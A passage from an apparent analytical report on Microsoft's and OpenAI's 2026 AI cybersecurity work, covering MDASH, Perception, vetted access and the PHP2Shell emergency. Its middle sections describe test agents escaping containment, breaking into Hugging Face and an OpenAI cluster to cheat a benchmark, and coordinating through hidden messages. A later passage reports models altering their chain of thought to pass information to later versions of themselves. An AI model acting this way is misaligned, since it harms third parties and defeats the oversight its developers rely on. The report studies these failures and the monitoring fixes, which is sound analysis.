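The tasks also differ in size, and MDASH sends GPT-5.4 the hard ones, which need longer reasoning and more attempts. If the hardest tenth of the tasks accounted for 44 percent of the old bill, the new cost would be about 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.1, or half the original. Each hard task would then cost about seven times as much as an ordinary one, which is quite plausible. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the small model may not be ten times cheaper.

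The launch post opens with a promise of "50% of the cost of leading models", but the only comparison it specifies is with MDASH's own earlier setup. A customer now using a single model from another company can't tell from this whether MDASH would be cheaper.

### How much came from the April deal

Most of these results probably didn't depend on the April deal. In the interview, which Microsoft published around the July launch, Kim said that he had joined about six months earlier and that his team had gone from design to a working product since, so the team must have begun well before 23 April. Microsoft had patched at least two of the Windows flaws by then and probably knew about many of the others, since fixing and testing Windows usually takes weeks.

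Microsoft wrote that it got its May CyberGym score with "generally available models". The setups it named in July used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3-Codex, none of which is a restricted cyber model. Microsoft could have used them under its ordinary license. By the end of July, OpenAI also had two newer generations of general models, so the headline result didn't require OpenAI's latest models.

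There is one exception. In June, Microsoft reported an experiment with GPT-5.5-Cyber, one of the restricted models. Microsoft took the 52 CyberGym tasks MDASH had failed and searched for the flaws again with a mixture of OpenAI models that now included GPT-5.5. It then tried three models on the final stage, proving the flaw:

| Model for the proof | Solved, of 52 earlier failures |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 19 |
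| GPT-5.5 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 23 |

This is the best public evidence that Microsoft received what OpenAI had promised, but it also suggests that the restricted model added little on this test. Two extra tasks out of 52 could easily be due to chance, and Microsoft cautioned that the data were too limited to show that the OpenAI models were consistently better at such proofs. Rerunning only the failures also favors every new setup, because the old one might have solved a few on a second attempt.

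GPT-5.5-Cyber was the only one of the three models to solve a task involving an audio decoder. It added code to display an important value inside the program, then kept changing the audio file until the value went above 128. This let it solve the problem by trial and error instead of having to understand the audio format. That approach would be useful to a defender, but one case doesn't establish that the other two models couldn't do the same.

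The model names don't fully show whether Microsoft benefited from the deal, because a setup listed as "GPT-5.5" might have run with or without OpenAI's usual safeguards. MDASH requests thousands of inputs that crash programs, and those requests would probably trigger OpenAI's monitor. The deal may therefore have helped Microsoft by reducing interruptions, a benefit that wouldn't appear in a benchmark table.

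OpenAI's general rules forbid customers to build vetted access into products for outsiders, and Microsoft offers MDASH to customers. It would make sense for Microsoft to sell a version with ordinary models and keep the restricted ones for its own code. That could also leave the deal's effects largely out of sight. Neither the May nor the June list of Windows flaws identifies the model that found each flaw, so we can't tell whether Microsoft has done this.

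### Perception and the autumn announcements

MDASH finds flaws in code, but most companies run a lot of software they didn't write and need to know which flaws are dangerous on their own networks. Microsoft introduced Project Perception on 27 July to meet that need. Its "red" agents look for ways to break in, "blue" agents investigate alerts and write rules for detecting attacks, and "green" agents decide which weaknesses matter most and coordinate the repairs. If MDASH reports a possible flaw in a program, Perception can check whether the company runs the affected version and whether an attacker could reach it.

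On 8 September, *Codename MDASH comes to Azure Government* (Phillips, 2026) announced a version of MDASH for US agencies. By then, Kim had set up a research group called FORGE (Frontier Offensive Research & Generative Exploitation) to automate finding and repairing unknown flaws. In October, *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* (Kim, 2026) described how the group was extending its search from Windows to the Linux kernel. That would help many organizations that don't buy Windows, and also Microsoft, since many Azure customers run Linux.

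On 17 November, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft dropped "Project" from the name and made part of Microsoft Perception generally available (Microsoft, 2026). According to *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026), four blue agents and the Recon Agent became generally available, while integrations and a feature for shielding vulnerable software remained in preview.

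Microsoft says Perception's Triage Agent can now handle about 80 percent of the alerts in a typical queue in Defender, its main security product. This figure measures the share of alerts on which the agent reaches a verdict. A security team would also want to know how often the verdict is wrong, and especially how often the agent dismisses a real attack.

The same week, Microsoft said its November security update had fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than 100 in March, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which cites Dark Reading. MDASH may well have contributed to the increase, but the total presumably also includes flaws found by outside researchers and other AI tools, including Anthropic's, which Microsoft had been testing since April.

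### Does Microsoft still need OpenAI?

iTnews' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding and cyber security* presents Microsoft's own models as a challenge to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. For routine work they are one, because every task that goes to MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is a task for which MDASH no longer needs GPT-5.4 or one of its smaller relatives. Microsoft also planned to use the model in more of Perception's work. OpenAI may even have helped to create its competitor. Kim's team supplied records of past MDASH scans for the small model's training, and OpenAI's models probably produced many of them.

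The small model is a poor substitute on difficult tasks. Tested alone on the ExploitGym benchmark, it scored zero in all three categories. Microsoft also set it to be cautious with ambiguous requests, and acknowledges that it may refuse legitimate defensive work. The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* concluded that Microsoft still relied on OpenAI for complex reasoning.

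MDASH depends more on having a strong model than on having OpenAI's. Microsoft built it so that engineers can swap in a new model by changing one setting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on the June proofs. TrendAI's system, which used Claude Opus 4.6 as its main model, scored higher than MDASH. If OpenAI withdrew its models, Microsoft could probably keep MDASH running with Anthropic's, though it would have to spend some money and retune the system. Microsoft has little reason to switch while its license to OpenAI's models runs through 2032.

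## July to November 2026: the security of OpenAI's own systems

Microsoft has published much about what it built with OpenAI's models, but very little about the protection it promised in return. Less than three months after the April announcement, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and another company's servers.

### What there was to protect

Defenders protect OpenAI's models from theft by outsiders by looking for signs of an intruder, such as an employee's account suddenly copying files it has never opened or a large data transfer in the middle of the night. Microsoft protects the customers it shares with OpenAI mostly through products those customers already buy.

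OpenAI also has to contain its own models while it tests them. A model that might try to break into other systems is already running on OpenAI's computers with OpenAI's permission. In a cybersecurity test, OpenAI has also told the model to hack something, so a defender has to notice when it starts hacking anything other than its assigned target.

The April wording plainly covers theft and shared customers, but it doesn't mention testing or containment. It also includes infrastructure and doesn't limit who or what the attacker might be, so the promise arguably covers a model that takes over one of OpenAI's servers, even if nobody had that in mind.

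### The July break-ins

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark, on several models in test environments meant to cut them off from the internet. It had left out the safeguards on its customers' models to measure the models' full hacking ability. The isolation failed, and agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, while those running on GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

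OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August together with a longer technical report, gives most of the dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents in a shared internal service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
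| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity knocks out the shared service |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI agent |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
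| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

OpenAI wrote in the technical report that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. One agent changed a private code repository, but the change never reached any released software.

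At OpenAI, the agents got full control of a cluster that supported its test environments, along with credentials for cloud services. They also created public entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. A failure to contain models can therefore give thieves a way in. OpenAI reported no theft of model weights and no effect on customer data or products.

The agents did all this to cheat on the ExploitGym benchmark, whose answers they thought Hugging Face might host. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the benchmark also checked how a solution was reached. OpenAI's version did not check this,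 so the further attacks did not raise their scores.

### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had warnings in June and July. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared service to pass messages and move through the network. The employees on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found evidence that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the service. They closed the routes they knew about, and the tests resumed two days later.

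According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July response did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant. The day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

An outside team from Microsoft reading the network logs might have noticed the same activity as OpenAI's staff. But it would also have needed to know which hacking was part of the test, and then to persuade OpenAI to stop an experiment that OpenAI's own employees thought could go on.

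### A slow disclosure

OpenAI's first statement described the attack only in outline. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, asked for a detailed transcript. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, Hugging Face wanted the agents' complete records and $100 million of computing power, and OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July.

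Hugging Face published a detailed timeline that day. OpenAI published seven bullet points on 28 July and spoke about the incident at the Black Hat security conference in August. It published its full report five weeks after the first disclosure, which is not especially slow for an investigation of this size. OpenAI is candid in the report about some embarrassing matters, including the decision of 27 June.

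A lawsuit in September sought a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI said the suit had no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). On 16 November California also sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

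### Who helped

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work. Its staff then switched to an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Vetted access is meant for defenders in this position, but OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its Trusted Access for Cyber program only after the attack (OpenAI, 2026).

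OpenAI named three outside organizations that helped with its own investigation. CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's understanding of what the agents had done and helped it find ways to reduce future risk. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, investigated why the models had behaved as they did.

OpenAI's July disclosure and updates, August account and technical report do not name Microsoft among those who helped. This is weak evidence that Microsoft helped little or not at all. OpenAI was under heavy criticism and had good reason to mention a partner with one of the world's largest security operations, but it probably did not name everyone, since it wrote that outside lawyers had the assistance of experts "including CrowdStrike".

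Microsoft would also have been an odd choice to check OpenAI's conclusions because it owned more than a quarter of the company. A skeptical reader would have trusted its verdict less than CrowdStrike's. Microsoft might have helped remove the agents from OpenAI's network, or advised on rebuilding it, without taking part in the published investigation.

The independent reviewers, METR and Redwood, had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI limited them to the attack on Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). Their review did not cover the agents' earlier efforts to escape the test environment and hack across OpenAI's network. Outsiders therefore have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of what happened on the systems that Microsoft had promised to help protect.

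### How Microsoft talked about it

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, made the company's best-known comment on the attack in an interview with the Financial Times. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人谈OpenAI“失控”事件：AI攻击崛起的警告 预防很重要* (2026), he regarded the attack as a warning sign and an important lesson, and thought such powerful tools needed extremely careful handling. He also expected precaution to matter more as models became more capable. The account contains nothing about Microsoft helping OpenAI respond.

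Suleyman was promoting MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, the small security model Microsoft had just launched, and a warning about AI attacks is useful publicity for a company that sells defenses against them. The warning could still be right, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot".

Suleyman was blunter in September. He found it astonishing how far the break-in had reached and that OpenAI had not known at first what its agents were doing, according to IT之家's *微软AI CEO苏莱曼：我们不应创造自己无法控制的东西* (2026). The remark is weak evidence that Microsoft's defenders were not watching OpenAI's research network closely, because it would have been awkward if they had been watching and missed the same activity. But Suleyman runs Microsoft's AI work, not its security, and may not have known what the defenders were doing.

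The companies had linked the April partnership to Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, so Microsoft could also have described its protective work in the initiative's July progress report. The report's summary, *Securing our future* (2026), doesn't mention OpenAI. Microsoft published it before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the summary could hardly have discussed the attack, but it could have discussed the promise to protect OpenAI. The omission is less surprising because the summary is mostly about Microsoft's own systems.

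The summary suggests that Microsoft had something useful to offer. Microsoft warned that serious break-ins usually come from several smaller gaps that an attacker can chain together, rather than from one missing control. This fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did. Microsoft had built a system of AI agents to look for such combinations. It examines a cloud service's code together with its login settings, network layout and state while running, and Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90 percent of what it found. That figure reflects the rate of false alarms and doesn't measure how many dangerous combinations the system missed.

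Microsoft had also extended network isolation across a million of its own resources and stopped 83 percent of its software-building pipelines from using unapproved sources of packages, leaving about one in six without that protection. These precautions are relevant, but nothing in the summary indicates that Microsoft applied them at OpenAI.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had two reasons to improve its security that August: the July incident and Astra, its next general model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A containment failure with a model at that level could be much worse than the July incident.

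OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August. It had also made or begun these changes:

- running risky code in more strongly isolated virtual machines, with separate layers of network restrictions
- monitoring the "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works, in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools
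- expecting staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false
- using its own models to attack its research systems regularly and look for gaps

The 30-minute rule may be the most useful change because it requires staff to have a reason to let a test continue after an alert. This addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff who received an alert had to find a reason to stop the test.

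OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident, so they should do well on it. Chain-of-thought monitoring also depends on the models continuing to write down their reasoning honestly.

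In mid-September, OpenAI reported six other cases of unexpected or concerning model behavior from the previous six months, according to 新浪财经 (2026), a Chinese financial news service. In response to the report, Suleyman described evidence that models had altered their own chain of thought to leave information for later versions of themselves.

OpenAI also searched its systems for ordinary flaws. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a sprint in which more than 250 people used the company's latest cyber models to find, check and fix vulnerabilities. The sprint led to what OpenAI calls a Defense Factory, an automated operation meant to do the same work continuously. OpenAI said Cloudflare, Ramp and Google were exploring a similar approach. In November it held another security sprint with an outside firm, Cathedral.

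SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI eventually expects AI models to do most security work, including defending against other models. That plan relies mainly on OpenAI's own staff and models, though Microsoft's defenders could still be useful.

### Whether July was a fair test

There is a strong case that OpenAI was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI chose the tasks, some of them perhaps impossible, left off the safeguards and restarted the tests after the first break-in. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for customers' models could make attacks on outside systems more than 100 times less likely in ExploitGym tests. Microsoft is not known to have had a say in any of these decisions. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the incident "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers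 Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*).

According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic and Meta reported that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems, in tests that were all connected with the testing company Irregular. Containing a model that is good at hacking was a new problem for the whole industry, and Microsoft had not promised to solve it.

The excuse is less convincing for what happened after the agents got out. From then on they behaved much like human intruders, collecting credentials, giving themselves more privileges and moving from one system to another. OpenAI compared them to traditional attackers working in a coordinated way. The alert that finally exposed them on 19 July was about unusual activity involving accounts and permissions, and Microsoft sells products that monitor for such activity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the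 incident offered a glimpse of what typical attackers would be able to do within months.

The events of July were a reasonable test of whether anyone was watching OpenAI's research network well enough to recognize an intruder and get it stopped, and for several weeks nobody did both. They were a poor test of whether Microsoft could protect OpenAI's models from theft, because no one is known to have tried to steal them.

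Microsoft's share of the responsibility for that failure depends on what OpenAI let it see. If Microsoft had no access to the research network's logs, its help with "infrastructure" did not cover some of OpenAI's most sensitive systems. If it did have access, it either missed the agents or failed to get the tests stopped. The affected cluster also ran in a public cloud that OpenAI did not name. If that was Azure, Microsoft was responsible for the underlying machines, but cloud companies normally leave customers to secure what they run on them.

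## August to December 2026: wider access and more attacks

OpenAI's promise to Microsoft rests on a general theory that if trusted defenders get strong AI models before everyone else, everyone becomes safer. OpenAI calls the time before attackers catch up the "defender's window". The theory depends on four claims:

1. Vetted defenders get capable models well before attackers do.
2. Defenders use that time to find flaws that attackers would otherwise find.
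3. The fixes reach vulnerable computers before attackers use the flaws.
4. Vetting keeps attackers away from the models in the meantime.

By December 2026 there was good evidence that defenders were finding far more flaws, but much less evidence that fixes were arriving in time. Many attackers did not seem to need the vetted models.

### A head start of a few months

By early September, thousands of people at about 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI. Their lead over attackers depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Brockman conceded that summer that several companies had released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with cyber capabilities "only a few months behind the frontier". He expected another open-weight model, due at the end of August, to speed up attacks considerably. Someone who runs such a model on their own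 computer has no account for the developer to monitor or ban.

Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that criminals could also buy jailbroken models and AI-powered hacking services on underground markets. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that AI companies' guardrails won't work in the long term. He points to smaller, cheaper open-source models, some of which run on a personal computer, and to groups of these models working together.

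OpenAI started from much the same facts in its April action plan. It thought advanced cyber capabilities would almost certainly spread around the world, and that criminals could already do real harm with mid-tier models. It concluded that withholding the best models from defenders would be a mistake, because attackers would not wait.

Both arguments depend on how long the gap lasts. If there were no gap, vetting would give defenders nothing that attackers lacked, except fewer refusals. If the gap were ten years, AI companies would have time to serve a few important firms first and everyone else later. A gap of a few months is a fairly good argument for giving many defenders access quickly, as long as they can get something useful done in that time.

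### Who should come first

OpenAI wanted to vet many defenders and set stricter conditions for the more permissive models, rather than release the models without restriction or limit them to "a small number of selected organizations". It gave high priority to companies whose work protects thousands or millions of others, including cloud providers and large security vendors. Microsoft is both a cloud provider and a large security vendor. Among industries, OpenAI would start with finance. It also planned to bring in US federal, state and local governments, and allied countries over time.

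The plan is also one of the few places where OpenAI described Microsoft's side of the April deal. OpenAI gave the partnership as an example of using outside experts to test its security, and wrote that the joint work would help protect its infrastructure and "disrupt threat actors seeking to misuse our technology". OpenAI therefore publicly counted Microsoft's help as part of its security within days of the announcement, although the GPT-5.5 safety report had left it out. The plan gives no further detail about what Microsoft would do.

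Anthropic favored "tighter control and restricted access", as Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) put it. There is a reasonable case for this, since a few dozen companies and open-source projects maintain software that nearly everyone uses, and when they fix a flaw, their users benefit without using the model themselves. Each additional account is also one more that a thief might steal. But many break-ins don't involve flaws in widely used software, and a software vendor can't find a forgotten password or a badly configured server on a hospital's own network.

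Microsoft took a position between the two in its policy statement of 1 May. It recommended "phased and controlled access", in which trusted defenders try out a powerful model under restrictions before a broader release. It did not say how many defenders the first phase should include or how long it should last, the main points on which OpenAI and Anthropic differed.

Microsoft focused more on what happens after someone finds a flaw. It warned that finding flaws faster improves security only if people can sort, confirm and fix them at the same pace. It was especially worried about open-source projects, many of which depend on small teams or volunteers who could be swamped by reports. It therefore wanted governments to invest in people who fix software, and to provide extra help when many flaws turn up at once.

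### Reaching the water company

The program started with banks and cloud providers, leaving smaller organizations to wait. OpenAI acknowledged in April that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities couldn't run advanced cyber models themselves. It proposed reaching them through intermediaries, such as companies that manage security for many clients.

TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* pointed out that this shifts more of the risk of oversight onto the intermediaries. It cited a report by the security company Guardz about hackers abusing remote management tools, which intermediaries use to look after their clients' computers. An intruder at one intermediary might reach hundreds of its clients, and might do so faster with a permissive model. Still, a small water company without security staff has few better options than relying on an intermediary.

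On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In the letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signers asked AI companies to provide access, "significant funding" and hands-on help, especially to critical infrastructure operators with small budgets. They asked governments to expand trusted access programs faster.

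The letter sets no amounts or deadlines, so Microsoft committed to very little by signing. It does sensibly propose that security companies measure progress by how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether their fixes work. The signers also advised organizations to use cheaper models for most of their systems and the most advanced ones for the hardest problems. This advice is partly in line with critics' view that widely available models can already do much of the work. Anthropic's signature suggests that the dispute over broad or narrow access had softened since April, at least in principle.

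After the letter, on 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in support for defenders with limited resources, a hundred times the value of the API credits it had promised in February. The support would start in the United States with water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, then expand to partner countries. OpenAI wanted recipients to use the full amount within six months.

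The billion-dollar figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI described it once as subsidized access to Daybreak and elsewhere as also covering training, technical support and partnerships. Subsidized access may not be free, and if OpenAI counts it at normal prices, the commitment costs the company less than a billion dollars in cash. A target for using up credits also measures consumption, so a utility could meet it by running many scans without fixing anything.

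OpenAI seemed aware of this problem, because it also announced a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves thousands of US public bodies. The center's staff and OpenAI would help a first group of defenders of government and water systems confirm findings, choose what to fix first and coordinate repairs. After recent attacks on US water systems, OpenAI had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. It reported that teams had developed and checked patches without interrupting water service, but it did not say how many utilities or flaws were involved.

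### More flaws fixed, but not always installed

Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is roughly what the theory predicts for the early months, when defenders have the better tools, but it could also mean that attackers had not yet caught up with the new flaws.

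A patch protects only the computers that install it, and Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, doubts that AI will speed up installation as much. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives his reasons. An attacker's AI agent can tell whether it has succeeded by checking whether the exploit works or the malware reports back. A defender often has no such signal. If nothing bad happens after a firewall change, the change may have worked, or nobody may have attacked.

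Mistakes also have worse consequences for defenders than for attackers. An attack can fail without harming the attacker, but a defender works on systems that people are using, and a bad patch can cut employees off from the company network. To a company's directors, that may look much like the attack the patch was meant to prevent. So a person has to weigh each risky action and take responsibility for it, which takes time. Chismon concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

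His argument is stronger for running a network than for writing software. A company that searches its own code for flaws has a clear signal, since an input either crashes the program or doesn't, and it can test a patch before any customer sees it. Microsoft's MDASH relies on this. Microsoft is therefore unusually well placed to benefit from early access, while a hospital that has to install Microsoft's patches on old machines gets less help.

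### The emergency in PHP

The October emergency over PHP, an open-source programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, tested most of the theory at once. In August the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in PHP with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google's Wiz security team, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, independently found this flaw and a second one some weeks later.

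The two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes the first as memory corruption that occurs when PHP runs out of memory. In the second, PHP uses data it should already have discarded. On some common servers, an attacker could trigger the problem before any of the website's own code ran, so careful programming by the site's owner would not have helped.

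OpenAI wrote in *Patch the Planet* that it led a coalition for two months to prepare for the disclosure. PHP's maintainers were in charge of the fixes, while companies such as Wiz and Cloudflare prepared other protections. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, Whittaker (2026) described the plan to get patches to the biggest web hosts before the public release on 21 October. That would protect a large share of the web before most attackers knew where to look.

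Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that the vulnerabilities leaked a day early. The NCSC and the EU's cyber agency advised organizations to take systems offline, and websites went offline before the patches were ready. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), server operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether they had installed it.

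At least one attacker had not needed the leak. Amazon recorded the first known attempt to use the flaws, made on 17 October, four days before the patches (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Whittaker thought skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

Accounts of what happened next differ, partly because they measure different things. Arghire reported "mass activity" soon after the patches came out, while Whittaker saw no wave of mass hacks. Both can be right, since many attempts may produce few break-ins. OffSeq, a small security company, recorded attempts from nine internet addresses in the first 48 hours, on decoy servers that attackers couldn't break into. As of late October, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria had seen evidence of successful attacks on other decoys but none of real breaches. As far as he could tell,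 none of the publicly available exploits worked. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the exploit in its headline as ravaging servers, which is hard to reconcile with those observations.

By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. This is hard to judge because successful preparation and a false alarm look much the same afterward. The early patches for large hosts probably prevented some attacks, but the flaws were also very hard to exploit, so there might have been few attacks anyway. Many servers remained unpatched, and Sanabria noted that PHP also runs inside old home routers, storage devices and office equipment that people rarely update.

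### What the PHP case says about early access

Calif said it used only generally available models and no special tools, and it thought knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. Wiz found the same flaws within weeks, partly with the same model, so a capable attacker could plausibly have found them too. This is the best evidence here for the critics' view that both defenders and attackers can do important work without restricted models.

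GPT-5.6 Sol was generally available, but vetted users could run it with fewer safeguards. OpenAI had supported Calif since the spring, and it isn't clear which safeguards applied to the audit.

Fewer refusals may well have mattered, because finding the bugs was not the only obstacle. Whittaker reported that researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but they couldn't exploit them and nobody fixed them. Ferreira reported that the maintainers had known of the bug for two years. Calif built working exploits, which turned a theoretical problem into an emergency. A model that refuses to write exploits is poorly suited to that job, so the case supports OpenAI's argument for giving vetted defenders more permissive access but weakens the argument that they need a stronger model.

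OpenAI used the experience to write a five-stage plan for handling flaws found by AI, under which a project's maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). Maintainers usually know best who depends on their software, but they also have the least time to spare. The PHP Foundation told Reuters that bug reports were rising while the number of contributors stayed about the same (Whittaker). If AI companies fund more audits without funding more maintainers, the audits will find flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

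### The attacks of the autumn

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally designed for red teaming that lets AI agents carry out attacks. They combined these with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-backed hackers were using it.

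The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They took minutes to find forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and they were noisy enough for defenders to detect fairly easily. The NCSC thought good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

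Only three weeks earlier, experts had reportedly seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found vulnerabilities. Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly exploiting old weaknesses rather than new ones. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that progress in frontier models changed the risk for all organizations.

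Officials had expected attacks to increase. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the US and the UK, warned that AI would transform attack and defense within months. Martin reported that Horne spoke on 3 November of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents.

AI-assisted attacks rose in the same months that OpenAI widened its vetted access, but that doesn't show the wider access caused the rise. The NCSC blamed open models and resold access, both of which attackers can use without passing OpenAI's vetting. Stolen or misused vetted accounts may have contributed, but the agency is not reported to have found any. The timing fits Brockman's prediction about open-weight models better, although hacking frameworks were also spreading. Some of the rise may also reflect better detection, since noisy tools are easy to count once investigators know what to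 look for.

The rise also doesn't show that the defenders-first approach failed, because there might have been more attacks without it, and nobody can count the break-ins that a patch prevented. Estimating the effect would require comparing similar organizations with and without early access, or at least tracking how many vetted defenders installed their fixes before an attack.

The autumn's attackers mostly got in through mistakes that organizations had made on their own networks, rather than through the kind of deep flaws in Windows, Linux and web browsers that vetted models had been most impressive at finding. Defenders can look for many of these mistakes with an ordinary model. Brockman asked the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website, and in about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, including a missing setting that would have let people forge email from him. It fixed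 them in roughly an hour. A hospital network is much harder to repair than a personal website, though, and somebody there has to approve each change.
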